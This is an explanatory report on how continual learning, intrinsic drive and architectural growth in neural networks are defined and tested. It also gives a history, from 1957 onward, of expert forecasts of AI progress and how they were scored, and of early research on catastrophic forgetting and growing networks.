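# Forecasting continual learning, intrinsic drive and architectural growth in AI: how expert estimates have gone wrong, and why

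## The three capabilities and how forecasts of them are judged

People often say that artificial intelligence (AI) lacks three abilities: continual learning, intrinsic drive and architectural growth. A system with continual learning would keep improving from experience after its release. One with intrinsic drive would explore and practise for motives of its own, and one with architectural growth would enlarge or rearrange its own structure as it learned. Since 1957, researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have predicted when advances in AI would happen, and some of their dates were decades too early or too late. Judging such forecasts requires knowing roughly how present systems learn, what would count as having each ability, and how to score a prediction.

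### Neural networks and their fixed weights

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of simple connected units called neurons. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron's activity affects the next. The network receives an input, such as a sentence, as numbers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights of their connections, adds up the results and passes a number on. In a language model, the final output is a probability for every possible next piece of text. The weights start out random, and after training they hold what the network has learned.

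Training means adjusting the weights, and the standard method is gradient descent. A formula called the loss measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. For each weight, the training program calculates a slope, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight were raised slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next examples.

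For example, a network might have a single weight, *w*, which multiplies its input. For the input 2, the right answer is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is −16, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight rises by 0.8, to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. After more steps, *w* settles at 3. Training a large language model applies the same procedure to billions of weights.

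Developers normally stop adjusting a model's weights before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing makes the safety tests meaningful, because people then use the same model that evaluators examined. It also protects the model from its users. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, points out that people acting in bad faith could otherwise teach a model racism, and that even well-meaning users could wear away its original training. When a chatbot recalls a user's name weeks later, it is reading from a separate database, and its weights have not changed.

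Some developers retrain their models very often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' responses into training data for its coding model and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor still tests each version before releasing it, so the process follows the usual order, only faster.

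### Continual learning

A system learns continually if it makes lasting improvements from new experience while in use, without losing earlier abilities. For example, a new waiter who hears once that a regular customer is allergic to nuts still knows it months later. He can also still carry four plates, even though he has learned the wine list in the meantime.

How much of an AI system has to change before the term applies? Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems by where the change resides. In-context learning adapts a model to material in its current input, and the adaptation disappears when the session ends. A storage-based system writes notes or instructions to an outside file and reads them back in later sessions. In a parameter-based system the weights themselves change after release. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026),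 a test for AI agents, covers the cases with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, *s* for whatever the system stores outside them, *e* for the new experience and *U* for the procedure that changes the system in response to that experience. When the weights are frozen, only *s* changes.

A model that saves notes has the weak version of continual learning, which is already widely used. One advantage of notes over changed weights is that other models can read them. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents with frozen weights, found that lessons stored by one model also helped others, so an organisation could share one agent's experience with all its agents.

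The strong version is a model that learns a job over six months as a person does. It would pick up the employer's preferences and the unwritten rules, and get better at tasks that no note describes. People disagree about whether a model could ever do this by taking notes. An article in *Transformer* compares a note-taking model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form memories and tattoos clues on himself. The article also quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without any special method. Judging systems by performance avoids this dispute, because a system that matched the six-month employee would have the strong version even if it relied only on notes.

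*Continual Learning Exam* partly tests for it. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in which the later ones draw on the earlier. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chips contain an outdated processor design. It lists the bug fixes the team has missed, then adapts one to the old design, and finally drafts the notice to customers about chips already on the market. An agent that fails an assignment never reaches the next. The model's weights stay fixed, but agents keep their notes from one task to another. The best of 17 configurations, Anthropic's Claude Code running the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each first failure.

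A pass rate of this kind mixes learning with skill the model already had at release. A cleaner test would run the same six months of work twice, once with an agent that keeps what it learns and once with a copy reset every morning. The first agent would demonstrate strong continual learning if it pulled steadily ahead of the copy, matched a human hire after six months, and still passed every test it had passed on its first day.

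The last condition is hard to meet together with the others. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) defines stability as the ability to retain performance on earlier tasks, and plasticity as the ability to learn from new data. The one-weight network shows why the two conflict. It has settled at *w* = 3 and outputs 6 for the input 2. A second task requires the output 5 for the input 1. Gradient descent moves *w* to 5, which is right for the new task, but the output for the input 2 becomes 10. A network with billions of weights has room for both tasks, but when it trains on the new data alone, the loss does not penalize changes to the old outputs. The result can be catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of earlier learning, which researchers first demonstrated in 1989. Freezing the weights prevents this, but it also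 prevents any new learning in the weights.

*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) measures plasticity as the gain on the current task after an update, and stability as the average change on earlier tasks. If an update raises the score on a new task from 40 points to 70 and lowers scores on earlier tasks by an average of 6 points, plasticity is +30 and stability is −6.

After long training, a network can also get worse at learning anything new, whether or not it has forgotten what it learned before. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained language models on eight languages in rotation. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy. Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. Those with 5 million and 12 million weights began to decline right after the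 first cycle, while one with 83 million began to decline only after the seventh. The largest model had 314 million weights, far fewer than a commercial model, so any estimate of how soon the decline would begin at commercial scale is an extrapolation.

### Intrinsic drive

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, that training pushes it to increase. The reward usually comes from outside, as when someone awards points for winning a game or writing a working program. Intrinsic drive is a motive to explore or practise that the system generates itself, with no outside reward for the task. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts an example from 1950, when the psychologist Harry Harlow observed monkeys taking to complex puzzles without any outside incentive.

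A motive can arise inside an animal without being intrinsic in this sense. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the example of hunger, which is an internal feeling but makes the animal search to get food rather than for the sake of searching.

Programmers can build a self-generated reward from improvement in a system's own predictions. If its error in predicting how a machine will respond falls from 40% to 25% during an hour of trying, it receives 15 points, whatever the machine is for. Many systems add such a reward to an outside one, with a coefficient that sets the balance. People write the formulas for both. But unlike an outside reward, which is a fixed function of the environment and is the same for the tenth win as for the first, the prediction reward depends on what the system already knows and falls to zero once it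 fully understands the machine.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong curiosity. A weakly curious agent investigates a subject assigned to it. It predicts how its surroundings will respond, corrects the predictions from what it observes, chooses actions for what they are likely to teach, and keeps the improvement after the session. When studying a new material, it would hold several rival hypotheses and run the experiment that best tells them apart, whereas an ordinary agent would generate many ideas and try them in any order. A strongly curious agent also chooses what to investigate. The paper argues that current language-model agents lack even weak curiosity, because they vary their outputs without updating a model of their surroundings, though it leaves open whether in-context learning might do some of this updating.

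*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a game from cognitive science to test five AI models against 175 people. On each of 144 turns, the player, an apprentice alchemist, chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Players did not have to learn all six recipes and earned nothing extra for doing so. A surprise exam followed. People got 40% of their guesses right during play and 64% in the exam, which means they had learned recipes they did not need. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B beat people during play, but their scores dropped sharply in the exam because they had kept using solutions they already knew. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost perfectly in the exam.

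These models mostly date from 2025, and a check with the newer GPT-5.4 did not change the conclusions. Even so, a high exam score is weak evidence of a drive, because a prompt told the models to play and the six goals came with the game. A test of the strong version would leave a system with time, tools and no assignment, and see whether it takes up projects, improves at them, and moves on when it has nothing more to learn from them.

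### Architectural growth

Architectural growth occurs when a network adds or rearranges its own units, layers or modules as it learns. Releasing a larger model every year does not count, because engineers fix the size of each model before training starts. An agent that writes itself a new software tool does not count either, because it changes the program around the network, not the network itself.

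Any method of growing a network must specify when and where to add neurons and what weights they start with. *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* (de Lambilly and Duffner, 2026) describes an image classifier that starts small and has a gate on every weight. Training penalises open gates, which prunes connections the network can do without. When the number of open gates stops falling, the program adds neurons to every layer and a new layer to every block, and pruning resumes. When the connections from new neurons to old ones started at zero, training pruned all the new neurons because they could not compete with weights that were already trained. Random starting values gave the new neurons a chance to become useful. The method reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with about 158,000 weights.

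This is the weak version, in which a network grows within one training run, for one task, by rules that people wrote. In the strong version, a system would grow after release. When it met a kind of work that its network could not handle, it would build the missing part and connect it without damaging the rest.

Researchers can test whether growth is worthwhile by comparing a growing network with a fixed one on the same data. Mounir, Douka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neuron-Level Architecture Growth*, using 12 datasets and three network designs that identify imagined movements from brain recordings. One growing network scored 2.9 points above its fixed counterpart with 57% as many weights. A second barely differed from its counterpart. The third did worse, but its counterpart had a different design, so the result is weak evidence about growth. The 2.9-point gain was smaller than the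 usual variation between repeated runs and appeared only in the average over 324 people. The study also capped network width, so that no growing network could become larger than its fixed counterpart. A test of the strong version would remove the cap, keep adding new tasks after release, and compare the growing network with a fixed one of the same final size.

### Scoring a forecast

A careful forecast of a date is a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to each year in which the event might happen and some chance to its never happening. Suppose a forecaster gives strong continual learning a 10% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2034 and 80% by the end of 2050. Her median is 2034, because she thinks the event is as likely as not to happen by the end of that year. A colleague might share that median but put nearly all his probability between 2033 and 2035. If the event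 came in 2029, he would be badly wrong while she would be only mildly surprised, yet a newspaper that printed only their medians would show them in agreement. A group's median, the middle answer among its members, can also hide a wide spread.

Scoring a forecast also requires a resolution criterion, a stated test of whether it came true. According to Transformer, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Some people are satisfied by a model that saves notes, while others will only accept one that matches the six-month employee.

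Forecasts with a clear criterion are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and a 40% forecast scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If it does not happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

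One event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because things with a 10% chance do happen. If one of ten questions comes true, a forecaster who always says 10% has an average squared error of 0.09, and one who always says 40% has an average of 0.18. Squaring the error also rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

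Forecasts of AI since 1957 have gone wrong by being too early or too late. If the event happens before the predicted date, perhaps decades before, the forecast was too late, and the size of the error is known that day. A forecast that was too early fails when its date passes without the event, but nobody can tell how far off it was until the event happens. With a loose criterion, the same forecast can count as too early or too late. Someone who in 2020 expected continual learning in 2030 was too late if saved notes count, but may still turn out to be too early if the standard is six months of learning on the job.

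## Predictions of human-level AI, chess and Go from 1957 to 2016

### The founders' forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the field's best-known early forecasts in a lecture that Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957. They predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. They also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would be computer programs or statements about such programs.

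*1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quotes Simon and Newell's reasoning at length. Their evidence was a handful of new programs, and Simon admitted that there were still very few successful examples. One program had learned to tell an A from an O, another played decent checkers, and a third designed small electric motors. Simon, Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written another that looked for proofs in logic using heuristics, rules of thumb that skip most of the possibilities but do not guarantee an answer. Simon and Newell believed that people solve hard problems the same way. They reasoned that a computer using heuristics was therefore already thinking, and that the range of problems it could handle would grow until it matched the human mind's.

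The logic program was weaker evidence than it seemed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that the program had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work of logic. The logician Hao Wang wrote a program without heuristics that proved all 52 in less than five minutes.

The chess forecast came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. In the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a chess specialist recalls laughing at the prediction because he had read about the program behind it and knew chess well. Deep Blue won by what the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines* describes as brute force, simulating millions of possible plays every second, rather than by imitating human selectivity. When the theorem forecast came true depends on which theorems count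 as important. A lenient judge could choose 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s.

Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite this from a 1965 book, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up many early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving others face to face. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so a person can keep a job that a machine could do if the machine is worth more elsewhere. Simon therefore expected people to still have work in 1980, but his claim about what machines would be able to do was wrong by decades.

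Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Like Simon, he reasoned from existing programs, which already played games, learned to play them, and handled abstract problems and some ordinary language.

Minsky may not have made a more extreme forecast attributed to him in *Life* magazine in 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that Shakey, a robot at Stanford, could travel around the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled agreeing with the AI researcher John McCarthy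 that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this range is from 1981, so what he expected in 1970 is unknown.

The mathematician I. J. Good pushed his dates back as time passed. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 his guess for a machine far beyond any human intellect was about 1994 (give or take ten years), 16 years later than his earlier date.

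### Dreyfus and other doubters

Some scientists expected slower progress. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which individual parts would have no easily described function and groups of parts would work together. This describes a neural network fairly well, although today's networks run on ordinary computers. In 1963 Shannon said he expected nothing spectacular from simulated neurons for a decade or two.

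By 1972, most of the field did not share the founders' optimism. That year, the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists working in or near AI. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42% thought they would take longer.

Dreyfus argued that the field had stalled, with early success in each branch followed by unexpected difficulties. In translation, researchers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, but ten years and about $16 million of US government money had not produced good translations. In chess, a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960, and Dreyfus wrote that no program could play "even amateur chess". He thought that human players used what he called fringe consciousness, an awareness of cues outside the focus of attention, to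 sense which part of the board mattered before counting out any moves. Programs, he argued, could only count out moves. He concluded that tasks requiring fringe consciousness would need an entirely different sort of computer.

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack, a chess program written at MIT. Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, took some pleasure in the defeat. His better objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the first decade's machines, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times their capacity could do. Deep Blue's victory later proved Papert right about chess.

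The optimists had neglected computing power too. In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6, a phone released in 2015, is 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

Dreyfus was more accurate about dates than the people he criticized, since no computer was close to the world chess title in 1967. Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus mistook the limits of those methods for limits on digital computers.

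### Go and radiology

The experts' dates were too late for Go, in which players surround territory with stones on a 19-by-19 board. A typical position allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so brute force is much less useful. Positions are also harder to judge. A chess program can roughly judge who is ahead by adding up the pieces, but the value of a Go stone depends on the stones around it and may not become clear for a hundred moves.

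From 2006, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search. They tested each move by playing many fast, partly random games from it to the end, counting the wins, and playing more games from the moves that did well. In 2008 a program beat a professional who had given it a head start of nine stones. By 2012 another needed only four, and in 2014 programs still needed about four. That year Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed that winning without a head start would take perhaps ten more years, though he said he did not like making predictions.

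It took less than two years. AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1.

AlphaGo kept the tree search but added two neural networks. The policy network estimated how likely a strong player was to choose each move. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from human games. A second version of the policy network then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind used positions with known winners from games played by this version to train the value network, which estimated the chance of winning from any position.

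During a match, AlphaGo explored the possible continuations one path at a time. At each position on the path, it followed the move with the highest total of two numbers, the move's average result so far and a bonus proportional to

*P* / (1 + *N*)

where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is how often the search has already tried it. With *P* = 0.4 and 99 tries, this ratio is 0.004. With *P* = 0.1 and one try, it is 0.05, so the search turns to the neglected move unless its results are clearly worse. When the path reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout and used the answer to update every move on the path. After thousands of repetitions, it played the move it had tried most often.

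Extending the trend in playing strength gave too late a date because the trend reflected what programmers could gain from more and better playouts, not when a network would learn to judge positions. Hardware explains part of the jump, since the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used more than 1,000 processors, but AlphaGo on a single machine still won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Results from the components were a better guide to the coming jump than the ratings were. In December 2014, researchers reported a network that predicted experts' moves 55% of the time and, without any search, beat an older Go program in 97% of games.

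In 2016, the year of the match against Lee, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made the opposite error. He said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the forecast as missed, because the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Strictly, the headcount tests Hinton's advice and not his claim about performance, since software could read scans better than radiologists without replacing them. The advice was bad either way, because a shortage of radiologists followed. A network that could judge positions was enough in Go because that was the main thing programs lacked, but reading images is only one part of a radiologist's job.

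### Ninety-five recorded predictions

Famous forecasts may be unusual, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a larger collection. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the named year when a forecaster gave one with a 50% chance. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years". The collection included his own prediction from 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by, as he mentions in *AI timeline prediction data*.

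The predictions commonly differed by fifty years, but many were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. They also tested and rejected a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

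They had expected experts to do badly, partly because people who predict human-level AI get no feedback on their earlier guesses. They also distinguished progress by grind, such as the steady improvement of computer chips, from progress by insight, whose timing is much harder to predict. One of their examples of insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century problem about prime numbers.

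The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that showed whether a prediction rested only on expert authority. As a result, both groups included some of the same people, among them I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

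Armstrong then regrouped the forecasters by field. Researchers working explicitly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, placed 54% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The clustering remains after the correction, but it is much weaker among other AI researchers.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 predictions, after Grace's research group removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person, and added a few that were missing. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Dates in public statements were roughly a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with exciting dates are more likely to publish them. The six predictions from before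 1980 all forecast a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, so the early forecasters probably were unusually optimistic. Even the cleaned collection is not a fair sample of opinion, because Muehlhauser found that about 70% of it came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of 1990s futurists, and one series of interviews.

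Armstrong and Sotala had also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with all the others. Both sets predicted AI within a similar number of years, so they suspected that recent forecasts had the same faults as the failed ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a selection effect. Suppose that in 1990 one person predicted AI in 10 years and another in 40. By 2012 only the first prediction could have failed, however poor the second was. Failed predictions are therefore mostly short-range ones, and their resemblance to the whole set is only weak evidence about recent forecasts.

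A forecaster who keeps saying "about twenty years" can be rational. If she gives human-level AI a 3% chance of arriving in any year, her median estimate is about 23 years away. If nothing happens for a decade and she still thinks the yearly chance is 3%, her median will again be 23 years away. Keeping the same figure would count against her if she had learned something that should have changed it.

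### A survey at the start of the deep learning boom

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked 549 people in 2012 and 2013 when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answers from the 170 people who replied (31%) were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean date for a 50% chance was 2081, because a few very late dates pulled it up.

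The sample leaned towards enthusiasts. People from two conferences on AGI supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. The median was 2050 among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at another of the conferences surveyed, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered, too few to show whether non-respondents would have given later dates.

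Respondents also chose one or more research approaches that they thought would contribute most to such a machine. Cognitive science was the most popular choice, at 48%. Artificial neural networks, which were about to transform the field, got 40%, and 33% of respondents chose methods not yet discovered.

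## How forgetting, curiosity and growing networks were first studied, 1989 to 1991

The founding papers on forgetting, curiosity and growth in neural networks appeared between 1989 and 1991, more than twenty years before Müller and Bostrom sent out their questionnaire in 2012. Later forecasts of these abilities were therefore predictions about solving known problems. The papers followed the spread of backpropagation, which efficiently calculates the slopes that gradient descent needs in a network with hidden units, the neurons between the inputs and the outputs.

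### The arithmetic experiment

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the first demonstration of catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They trained a network on simple addition in two stages, which French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network first trained on the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got them all right. It then trained only on the 17 "twos" facts (2 + 1 to 2 + 9 and 1 + 2 to 9 + 2).

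Within five trials on the twos, the share of ones facts that the network answered correctly fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and after 15 trials in all the network could not answer any. (The sums 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 belong to both sets, so the final count presumably leaves them out.)

People forget much more slowly. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had people learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. People forgot the old pairs only gradually as they learned the new ones. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task closer to this one, it again lost the old pairs abruptly.

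Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, confirmed the problem with a different kind of test. He trained networks on items one after another, then tested how well they had retained them. The networks rapidly forgot even well-learned items as they learned new ones. More learning also did not steadily improve their ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse, which would be odd in a person. Ratcliff tried several types and sizes of network, so the arithmetic result is unlikely to have been a quirk of one design.

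Researchers already knew that new learning disturbed old learning in these networks, but nobody had measured how badly. French reports that McCloskey and Cohen thought the effect had received little attention because people described it as mild or easy to avoid.

### Why a new update overwrites an old one

A simple network with two inputs multiplies the first by a weight, *w*₁, and the second by another weight, *w*₂, and adds the results. In the old task both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2, which the network gives when both weights are 1. In the new task the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the right answer is 3.

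The network's first output on the new task is 1, which is too low, so gradient descent raises *w*₁ until it reaches 3. It leaves *w*₂ at 1, because a weight has no effect on the output when its input is 0. The network now gets the new task right, but its output on the old task has risen from 2 to 4.

The network had room for both tasks, since *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1 would have solved them together. Gradient descent did not find those weights because the error on the new task does not depend on *w*₂ at all. For a network of this simple kind with a squared error, each step on the new task changes the old output by

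Δ*y*(old) = 2*η* · *e*(new) · (*x*(old) · *x*(new))

where *η* is the step size and *e*(new) is the right answer minus the output on the new task. The last factor multiplies each input in the old task by the matching input in the new one and adds the products. Here it is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. If the two tasks used entirely separate inputs it would be 0, and the new learning would do no harm.

The addition facts overlap heavily, because 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 share the 4. A network also forgets when two tasks produce overlapping patterns of activity in its hidden units. The overlap is useful too, because it lets a network that has learned 2 + 4 make a reasonable guess at 2 + 5. French traces both effects to storing all the knowledge in a single set of weights. A network with separate weights for every sum would forget nothing, but learning one sum would not help it with any other.

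Alternating between the tasks solves the problem in the small network. Starting from *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = 1, training on the old task lowers both weights by 1. Training on the new task then returns *w*₁ to 3 but leaves *w*₂ at 0, so the output on the old task is 3 instead of 4. After another round it is 2.5, and with further rounds it approaches 2. *APECS*, which presents a model of associative learning and memory, argues that larger networks can also hold both sets of knowledge if training alternates between them, so the order of training causes the problem.

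McCloskey and Cohen knew this too. According to Wikipedia's *Catastrophic interference*, they contrasted learning one set after another with learning everything together, and tried several other remedies without success. But training on everything together requires keeping all the old examples and retraining on them whenever something new arrives. A person can learn the twos table without relearning the ones table at the same time.

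How much a network appears to have forgotten depends partly on the test. McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff counted an old answer as forgotten if the network no longer produced it closely enough. Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old material. They often found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn it very quickly. This meant that some of the old knowledge was still in its weights, though later work found cases in which it was not.

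The researchers who first proposed remedies also disagreed about the cause. In 1990 Chris Kortge argued that backpropagation was to blame, not shared weights as such. He trained a network to reproduce its input and used the difference between input and output to measure what was new. His learning rule made larger changes to weights connected to the unfamiliar parts of a pattern. This reduced the forgetting but did not end it. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the ability to learn continually.

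### A network that adds its own units

Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to make training faster, so they designed a network that grows. Others had already built networks that added units within a single layer. *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* (Fahlman and Lebiere, 1990) described a network that added new layers on top of old ones.

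Fahlman and Lebiere blamed the slowness of backpropagation partly on what they called the moving target problem. All the hidden units change at once, so each is adapting to a network that keeps changing around it. If a network has two subtasks, A and B, and A causes more of the error, all the units may adapt to A and neglect B. Once they have solved A, they may all shift to B, and the error on A returns. To avoid this, Fahlman and Lebiere trained one hidden unit at a time and then never changed it again.

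Their network starts with no hidden units. Each input connects directly to each output, and training adjusts these connections until the error stops falling. If it is still too high, the program creates a pool of candidate units with different random weights. Each candidate receives all the network's inputs, plus the outputs of any existing hidden units, but its own output does not yet affect the network.

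The program then trains each candidate to track the remaining error. It adjusts the candidate's incoming weights to maximize

*S* = Σₒ | Σₚ (*V*ₚ − *V̄*)(*E*ₚ,ₒ − *Ē*ₒ) |

Here *V*ₚ is the candidate's output on training example *p*, *E*ₚ,ₒ is the remaining error at output *o* on that example, and the bars mark averages over all examples. The score is high if the candidate's output tends to rise when the error rises, or to fall when the error rises.

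For instance, suppose a network's single output has errors of +1, +1, −1 and −1 on four examples. A candidate whose outputs are 1, 1, 0 and 0 scores 2. One whose outputs are 1, 0, 1 and 0 scores 0, because it is active equally often for positive and negative errors. The first candidate is useful because the network can cancel all four errors by connecting that candidate to the output with a weight of −2 and adding a constant 1 to the output.

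The program adds the best candidate to the network and permanently freezes its incoming weights. It then retrains all the connections to the output units and, if the error is still too high, starts again with a new pool of candidates. Each new unit can use the outputs of all the earlier ones, so it can detect more complicated features than they do.

Fahlman and Lebiere tested the method on the two-spirals problem, which was very hard for backpropagation. The training set has 194 points on two interlocking spirals, each of which winds three times around the centre. The network has to identify which spiral a point belongs to from its two coordinates. The method succeeded in all 100 runs, using between 12 and 19 hidden units and an average of 1,700 epochs, or passes through the training set. Standard backpropagation had needed 20,000 epochs with a hand-designed layout of 15 hidden units, and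 Fahlman's own faster variant, quickprop, had needed 8,000 with the same layout.

The saving in computation was larger, because the growing network was small for much of its training and did not send errors backwards through its connections. An average run took about 19 million basic multiplications, compared with about 438 million for quickprop and 1.1 billion for standard backpropagation.

The growing network did less well on another test, the parity problem, in which a network has to determine whether an odd number of its inputs are 1. With eight inputs, the growing network needed an average of 357 epochs, while quickprop needed about 86 in a larger fixed network. Fahlman and Lebiere included the quickprop figure in their longer report on the method but left it out of the shorter conference paper.

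The spirals result also measured only how well the network fitted its training points, and a network that can keep growing can fit a small set by adding units. By the connection rules in the paper, a 15-unit network for the spirals has 168 weights, almost as many as the training points. Fahlman and Lebiere did test their networks on new examples, using a ten-input version of parity. The networks got 96% of the remaining patterns right after training on half of the 1,024 possible patterns, and 90% after training on a quarter.

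This is architectural growth only in the weak sense, but the two researchers expected more from it. They wrote that users would no longer have to guess a network's size and layout in advance, and that the method could build deep networks without the usual slowdown. They also thought it would suit incremental learning, in which a trained network learns new information.

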